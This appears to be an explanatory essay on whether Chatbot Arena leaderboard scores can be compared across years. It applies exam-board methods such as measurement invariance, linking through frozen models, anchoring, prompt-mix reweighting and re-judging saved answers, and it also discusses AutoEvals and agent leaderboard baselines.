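Exam boards have a similar problem. They need to know whether a 70 this year is as good as a 70 last year, even though the students, questions and examiners have changed. Educational testing has methods for this, which apply to Arena if we treat models as students, prompts as exam questions and voters as examiners. The comparison is harder on Arena because almost every battle has a new question and a single examiner, but easier because a frozen model, unlike a student, learns nothing between exams.

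### Equal quality and equal results

A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. William Meredith's *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993) is a standard reference for the idea, which in symbols is

P(result | ability, group) = P(result | ability)

On Arena, the groups can be languages, professions or years. If the ranking is invariant across years, the chance that a model of a given quality beats another of a given quality is the same in 2023 as in 2026.

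Stricter voters don't necessarily break this rule. Suppose a voter's impression of an answer equals the model's quality, minus the difficulty of the prompt (d), minus the voter's strictness (s). The difference between the two impressions is then

(a − d − s) − (b − d − s) = a − b

Harder prompts and stricter voters don't affect which model wins a comparison as long as they count equally against both models. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that voters in 2024 rejected unchanged pairs more often but still preferred the stronger model about as often as before.

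The cancellation fails when a prompt or a voter is harder on one model than on the other. The same problem occurs in exams, where a maths question about cricket scores may be harder for American pupils than for equally able English pupils. Test designers call this differential item functioning, and they look for it by matching pupils on total score and comparing how the two groups did on that one question. Suppose two models' Arena scores imply that model A beats model B in 64% of battles, but A wins 66% on English prompts and 55% on Russian ones. A's lead is then 115 points in English and only 35 in Russian. Researchers who split votes by language, topic or age have found many differences of this kind, so Arena's ranking is not invariant across groups. It can still be comparable across years if the mix of groups hardly changes, or if the groups agree about the models being compared.

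The check can miss some changes because it compares each question with the other questions. If all chatbots improved equally in Russian at the same time, the results of battles between them would not show it.

### Order, gaps and levels

Claims about Arena scores differ in how much the scales being compared must have in common, just as claims about temperature do. Two thermometers can show the same day as warmer even if one uses Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. Comparing how much warmer it was requires the same unit, and comparing single readings also requires the same zero.

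| Claim | What has to stay the same | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A is stronger than B in both years | The majority's preference for A | Groups that prefer B become more common |
| A 100-point lead is equally large in both years | Also the unit: the share of undecided votes, how well prompts separate models, the share of careless votes, the statistics | More expert prompts, which widen the gaps between models |
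| A score of 1,300 stands for the same quality in both years | Also the zero: a reference that people judge in the same way in both years | The anchor model does worse on newer prompts |

The order of the models is the easiest result to defend, especially for models that are far apart in score. A chart of scores over several years also requires a 100-point gap to mean the same thing throughout, including between models from different years. Showing that chatbots have reached some fixed level of quality further requires a reference from outside the votes, because votes measure only differences between models.

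### How rejections shrink a lead

A strict voter judges both answers by the same standard, so strictness doesn't change which one the voter prefers. But stricter voters choose "both are bad" more often, which affects the scores if those votes count as half a win for each model.

In the frozen-pair data, 63.9% of votes were decisive. Where the models were at least 20 points apart, the stronger one won 66.7% of the decisive votes. Treating these as the figures for one typical pair, the stronger model's share of wins is

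0.64 × 66.7% + 0.36 × 50% = 60.7%

That is a lead of 75 points. If only half of the votes are decisive, the same preference gives 58.4%, or 59 points.

| Decisive votes | Stronger model's share of wins | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.4% | 59 |
| 64% | 60.7% | 75 |
| 72% | 62.0% | 85 |
| 100% | 66.7% | 121 |

In all four rows, people who choose a winner favour the stronger model by two to one. The share of votes that pick a winner could plausibly fall from 64% to 50%. In 2024 it fell by 1.96 percentage points a month on unchanged pairs, and at that rate a 14-point fall takes about seven months.

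The effect may have reversed later. Among the top 25 models, rejections had dropped to about 9% by early 2026. If ties stayed at 19%, then 72% of votes would be decisive and the lead would be 85 points. Leads would therefore have shrunk and then grown without anyone changing their mind about which model was better.

Undecided votes also limit how large a lead one model can show over another in their head-to-head battles. A model that wins every decided vote leads by 263 points if 36% of votes are undecided, and by 191 points if half are.

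#### What the code does with these votes

The notebook in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* shows that LMSYS's early code counts rejections as ties. One version of the code enters each battle twice, so a win becomes two wins for the winning model, and a tie or a rejection becomes one win for each model.

The evidence for the current leaderboards is less direct. LMArena says its Arena-Rank package runs all of them. Its short example loads the votes released in July 2025, including "both are bad" votes, and fits the ranking without removing any. The announcement doesn't explain how the package scores "both are bad" votes. Arena writes in its description of AutoEvals, an automated rating system from 2026, that ties may come from "two similarly strong responses or two similarly weak ones", which suggests that it still treats both kinds of tie alike. Anyone could settle this by running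 the package on a few invented votes.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of the July 2025 votes, instead gives a model 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss or a mutual rejection. In the earlier example, stricter voters raised the number of rejections from 10 to 28 in 100 battles. Model A's average would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 under the Stanford coding, but only from 0.65 to 0.62 if each rejection counts as half a win. The Stanford coding is therefore much more sensitive to how strict voters are, which makes it useful for measuring satisfaction but worse for comparing models across years.

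Chen and colleagues calculated ratings with and without ties and rejections and found a correlation of 0.999 between the two sets. This suggests that leaving out those votes has little effect on the order of the models, but correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the ratings. If leaving them out made every gap between models 60% larger, the correlation would still be perfect.

In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson proposed a better treatment of ties, adding a separate parameter for them to the Bradley–Terry model. For a single pair, A's odds against B then depend only on the decisive votes, and the lead would be 121 points in every row of the table. Arena could estimate this parameter separately for each year. "Both are bad" votes would need their own parameter, because two weak models receive more of them than two strong ones. Chen and colleagues suggest changing the voting page instead.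 In every battle, voters would choose the better answer and separately say whether each answer is acceptable.

### Linking two years through shared models

Exam boards often use a method called linking, in which two years' papers share some of the same questions. If the second year's class does better on the shared questions, it is probably the stronger class. If it does better only on the other questions, those were probably easier than the first year's.

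Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same prompt almost never recurs on Arena with different pairs of models, so prompts offer little basis for linking rankings from different years. But some models stay on the site for a long time. Someone could fit each year's votes separately and then use the models that appear in both years to line up the two sets of scores.

Suppose three frozen models score 1,100, 1,150 and 1,200 in 2024 and 1,040, 1,090 and 1,140 in 2026. The 60-point drop doesn't mean the models got worse, because each year's fit has its own arbitrary zero. Adding 60 to every 2026 score puts both years on the 2024 scale, where a new model that scores 1,400 in 2026 gets 1,460.

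In practice, the shared models' scores would rarely shift by such similar amounts. If their 2026 scores were 1,040, 1,150 and 1,110, the drops would be 60, 0 and 90 points, or 50 on average, and the new model's adjusted score would be 1,450. Linking the years through only one of the three models would give 1,460, 1,400 or 1,490, depending on the model. The choice of shared models alone adds a standard error of about 26 points, regardless of the number of votes. PISA, the international school test run by the OECD, adds a "link error" for this when it compares results from different years. Arena's confidence intervals don't include one, because Arena fits all years together and assumes that each model's strength stays constant.

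Linking also requires that both exams test the same subject. A spelling score can't be converted into an arithmetic score. If the prompts were mostly short questions in 2023 and mostly long coding tasks in 2026, estimates of the link would vary with the choice of shared models, too widely for a careful exam board to publish one.

Small changes in how a test is given can also affect its results. In 1986 the US National Assessment of Educational Progress recorded a drop in reading scores that was too large to believe. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), traced much of it to changes in the test booklets. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The organisers had checked for this effect by giving the old and new booklets to similar groups of pupils at the same time. Arena could make a similar comparison before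 changing its voting page by randomly sending visitors to the old or new version for a few weeks.

### One anchor or many

When LMArena compared scores from different periods in July 2025, it fixed Mixtral's score at 1,114 and wrote that this made the scores comparable. This gives the periods a common reference point, but only by convention. Suppose people start asking for things that Mixtral does badly, and it loses 30 points relative to every other model. Since its score is fixed, all the other scores rise by 30, and a reader would see progress in models that haven't changed. An equal rise in all the other models' scores is a sign that Mixtral's relative performance has changed.

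The zero point can also change when someone chooses another anchor. An earlier version of LMSYS's code fixed LLaMA 13B at 800. Chen and colleagues set the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,000, while LMSYS scored it at about 1,150 in December 2023. Readers can compare individual scores from different publications only after checking which anchor each publication used.

Using the average of several frozen models as the anchor is safer. If one of ten falls 30 points behind, the average drops by only 3. The average does not protect against changes that all ten share, which are likely if the anchors are all small open models from the same year.

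#### Reference pairs

Frozen pairs can also correct an absolute measure such as the rejection share. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much rejections rose every month on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that rise from the rejections on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19, so the rise on other pairs predicted about 86% of the original trend. After the correction, three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

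A company could use the same method when customers complain about its chatbot. If rejections of the chatbot rose from 15% to 24% while rejections of the reference pairs rose by 8 points, the adjusted rise would be only 1 point. Without the adjustment, the company might look for a fault that doesn't exist.

The test shows that voters became stricter with different models at a similar pace, at least until August 2024. It doesn't show why, because the subtraction would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they affected all pairs equally. The method also doesn't correct the Arena score, which depends mainly on which model wins.

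A frozen pair, meaning two models that haven't changed, can help check whether a point represents the same difference in both years. If X led Y by 100 points in 2024 and by 80 in 2026, the gap shrank by a fifth. If the gaps in most other frozen pairs also shrank by a fifth, a single rescaling would make the scores comparable. If some gaps grew and others shrank, voters rewarded different things in the two years, and rescaling can't correct for that.

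This check would require few resources. With 10,000 decisive votes on each date, the change in a pair's lead would have a margin of error of about 10 points. By early 2026 the site was collecting about 200,000 votes of all kinds a day. Open-weight models can be run again at any time, so Arena could permanently keep a dozen of them in the pool shown to visitors. Visitors would sometimes get an outdated answer, but that seems acceptable for a scale that stays consistent over time.

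### A fixed prompt mix

If the prompts have changed, analysts can reweight the votes so that each kind of prompt counts as much in one year as in the other. Each vote gets the weight

share of that kind of prompt in the chosen mix / its share among the votes

Suppose A beats B in 70% of battles about code and in 50% of all others. If code makes up 20% of prompts in the first year, A wins 54% of battles overall and leads by 28 rating points. If code makes up 40% in the second year, A wins 58% and leads by 56. We can make the second year comparable with the first by giving each vote on code a weight of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and each other vote a weight of 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33. A's share then returns to 54%, which is correct because only the prompts have changed. With these weights, 10,000 votes give about as much precision as 8,600 unweighted ones.

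Reweighting assumes that people judge prompts of the same kind in the same way in both years. If coding tasks have become larger, for example, it corrects only part of the change. The same classifier must have labelled both sets of prompts, and both models need votes on every kind of prompt. A retired model has no votes on kinds of prompt that became common after its removal.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* presents PP-Rank, a method that corrects for how often the site draws each pair of models but treats the mix of prompts as fixed. If the prompts of 2026 differ from those of 2023, someone has to decide which mix the scores should describe before the method can help.

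No choice of task mix is neutral. Under the 2023 mix, a model gets little credit for tasks that hardly anyone tried then. The 2026 mix gives those tasks more weight, but the old models' scores then depend on the few votes they received for them. Publishing the comparison under both mixes would show whether the choice matters.

### Strengths that change over time

Statisticians can also let each model's strength vary, for instance by assuming that it changes by a small random step each month:

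strength this month = strength last month + random step

The size of the typical step then matters as much as K did in Elo. A very small step gives a result close to Arena's single fit, while a large one makes each month's scores depend on few votes and fluctuate.

LMSYS gave up time-varying ratings partly because most language models do not change after training. Such ratings could still be useful, because a shift in an unchanged model's rating would reflect changes in the conditions under which it was compared. If a model with published weights slowly lost 40 points against other unchanged models, then voters had come to like its answers less, the prompts had come to suit it less, or the service that runs it had changed. To compare ratings across months, the analyst would still have to hold something constant, such as the average rating of the unchanged models.

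Time-varying methods also better reflect the uncertainty in retired models' ratings. In Glicko, a rating system from chess, the uncertainty in a player's rating grows while they don't play. Suppose a model's strength relative to current models typically shifts by 5 points a month. After 24 months without votes, its margin of error from these shifts alone would be about 48 points. On Arena's leaderboard, a retired model's margin depends on how many votes it received, not how long it has been gone, so a model that left in 2024 can appear as precisely measured as one that is still on the site.

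### Judging saved answers again

The strictest approach is to keep the prompts and answers as well as the models. Chen and colleagues point out that users still give frozen models new prompts. Reusing the saved prompts and answers would keep the task the same. Arena could show visitors some of the old conversations it has already released and compare the new votes with the original ones. With 1,000 saved battles judged once on each date, a change in the rejection share would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

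If new voters judged saved battles from earlier years, changes in the models, the services that run them or the prompts couldn't affect the comparison with the original votes. The comparison would still have two weaknesses. First, the original voters judged answers to their own questions, while the new voters would judge answers to a stranger's, and the two groups may want different things. The site could measure this effect by showing some brand-new battles to people who didn't write the prompts. Second, some answers go out of date. A correct answer in 2023 about the newest phone is wrong in 2026, so the set should leave out questions like this.

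Visitors may also differ between the two dates, in which case the result would reflect both stricter standards and a different group of people. Chen and colleagues propose a panel in which the same people rate fixed answers at intervals, which could show whether individuals change their standards. Repeating the test with new recruits each year would show whether standards change among the public.

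### Automated judges as a constant voter

On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, scores that come from an AI judge instead of visitors. The judge is a reward model trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people prefer, and it gives each answer a single number. To rate a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts from the site and uses the judge to compare its answers with those of other models. The difference between two answers' numbers gives a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. Arena then includes these judgments in the usual ranking, together with human votes on the other models. The leaderboard labels the result as an AutoEval score until enough people have voted.

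To test this, Arena trained a judge on votes up to the end of April 2026 and had it rate models released later. The judge's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later human ranking. In direct comparisons among more than 40 models, the judge picked the better model over 90% of the time when the two were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

A judge like this could help with comparisons over time because its standard stays the same unless someone retrains it. A judge trained only on votes from 2024 could rate answers from 2023 and 2026 by the same standard. Arena, however, calls human preferences "a moving target" and trains its judge to follow recent trends as well as older votes. That is sensible for predicting next month's ranking, but it means the judge's standard changes along with the public's preferences.

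Keeping a copy of the rating model from each year would be more informative. If the 2024 and 2026 copies rated the same saved answers differently, the difference would come from the votes they were trained on. Those votes differ in prompts and chatbots as well as in voters, so the experiment would work best with training sets matched by kind of prompt.

An unchanging judge keeps the preferences of the voters it learned from, including their mistakes. If voters in 2024 rarely checked references, the judge probably learned to accept invented ones. It may also do poorly on answers unlike those it learned from, and many answers in 2026 solve problems that no chatbot could solve in 2024. The correlation of 0.98 doesn't show how well the judge handles such answers, because it covers only models released in the few months after the judge was trained.

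Training on comparisons teaches the judge only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so its ratings also don't automatically measure a level of quality. It could add 5 to its rating of every answer about poetry and still make the same predictions. To learn what counts as acceptable, it has to treat "both are bad" votes separately from ties. Arena says that ties need explicit treatment but doesn't describe how it handles them.

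PP-Rank uses current human votes to correct the judge's verdicts. It takes the judge's average verdict on a large set of prompts and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge on the prompts that people voted on. The correction grows if public taste has moved away from the judge's verdicts. The PP-Rank paper proves that, unless the judge is perfect, a site has to keep drawing pairs partly at random for human votes. A judge that stays the same can therefore provide a stable scale, and current votes can show how far the public has moved away from it.

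### A moving baseline for agents

Arena's agent leaderboard opened in June 2026. Instead of votes between two answers, it uses signals such as whether users approve of the result, praise it or complain, and whether the agent calls tools that don't exist. Arena picks the model for each session at random and reports how much better each model's outcomes are than a baseline, typically an equal mix of all the models in the draw.

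Approval and complaints are absolute judgments, so stricter users would lower a model's score on them. But they would also lower the baseline, so the difference between the two would hardly change. However, the baseline also rises as models improve. Suppose four models succeed in 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of tasks. The baseline is their average, 65%, so the best model scores +15. If a new model with 90% replaces the weakest, the average rises to 75% and the former leader drops to +5, although it works as well as before. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking reflects current strengths. Comparing scores from two dates would require the same baseline models on both, preferably frozen versions.

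The signals have changed too. Until 30 September 2026, the "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model got no credit for getting the task right the first time. On 12 October, Arena replaced a score for recovering from failed commands with one that counts how often commands fail. In both cases, Arena said it would publish older scores recalculated under the new definition. This is the right way to change a measure, because it lets readers compare all dates by the same rule. Arena revised the agent method again on 18 November and introduced a new overall index.

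### Why a live ranking should move

All these remedies keep something fixed from year to year, which would be a mistake for many readers. Someone choosing a chatbot in late 2026 doesn't care which one hobbyists would have preferred in 2023. If people now want help with long coding projects in Portuguese, a useful ranking should reward models that provide it. Statistical offices likewise update the basket of goods used to measure inflation, because an index based on typewriters and film cameras would no longer reflect what most people buy.

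Chen and colleagues similarly argue that if people's needs have grown, a measure of their satisfaction should show that older models no longer meet those needs. A fixed standard also stops being informative once every good model meets it.

Still, a ranking based on changing preferences is a poor measure of progress, because when a model's score falls, readers can't tell whether the model got worse or people came to want more. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a current measure and a fixed one side by side, and Arena already has most of what it would need. The live leaderboard can keep reflecting current preferences, while a second series uses the same frozen models, the same mix of prompts and some saved answers. The gap between the two would show how much people's demands have changed.

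### Comparing two dates

Arena has no such second series, so anyone comparing years has to start from its published history. Its dataset is divided into 14 subsets by leaderboard and, for some, by style control. Each subset has a "latest" part, which contains only the newest ranking, and a "full" part, which contains every published ranking with its category and date. A reasonable comparison could go as follows.

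1. Choose one subset, one category and two dates from the "full" part. Use the version without style control if either date is before August 2024.
2. List the models that appear on both dates. Leave out names that may refer to a changing model, and scores that Arena has rebuilt from different votes. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.
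3. For each shared model, subtract the earlier score from the later one. The median is the shift in the zero, so subtract it from all the later scores.
4. Compare the spread of the shared models on the two dates. If their standard deviation went from 100 points to 80, the unit has probably shrunk.
5. Calculate the lead of the newer model over the older one, and check whether the two were ever on the site at the same time. If they weren't, the lead depends entirely on other models.

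The shared models will seem steadier than they are, because each published ranking also includes votes from earlier years. In the earlier example of pooled votes, A went from 50 points ahead of B to 30 behind, a change of 80 points, but the published lead would have fallen by only 7. The full change is visible only when each period is fitted separately, which requires the votes themselves. Arena-Rank can do this with the votes Arena has released.

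Anyone who compares rankings from different years should specify whether the result concerns the order of two models, the gap between them or a level of quality. They should also give the subset, the dates, the number of models the rankings share and how far those models moved relative to one another. They should include the rank spread too, because it can be very wide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* reports that the first-placed model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

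A comparison should also list changes in method between the two dates, especially the new weights of July 2025, the new filters of January 2026 and the direct-chat votes of May 2026. With invented figures, a complete statement might read: "On the text leaderboard without style control, C's score in June 2026 was 180 points above A's in June 2024. The 40 models on both lists moved by up to 25 points relative to one another. A and C were never on the site together, and Arena changed its weights, filters and sources of votes between the two dates."
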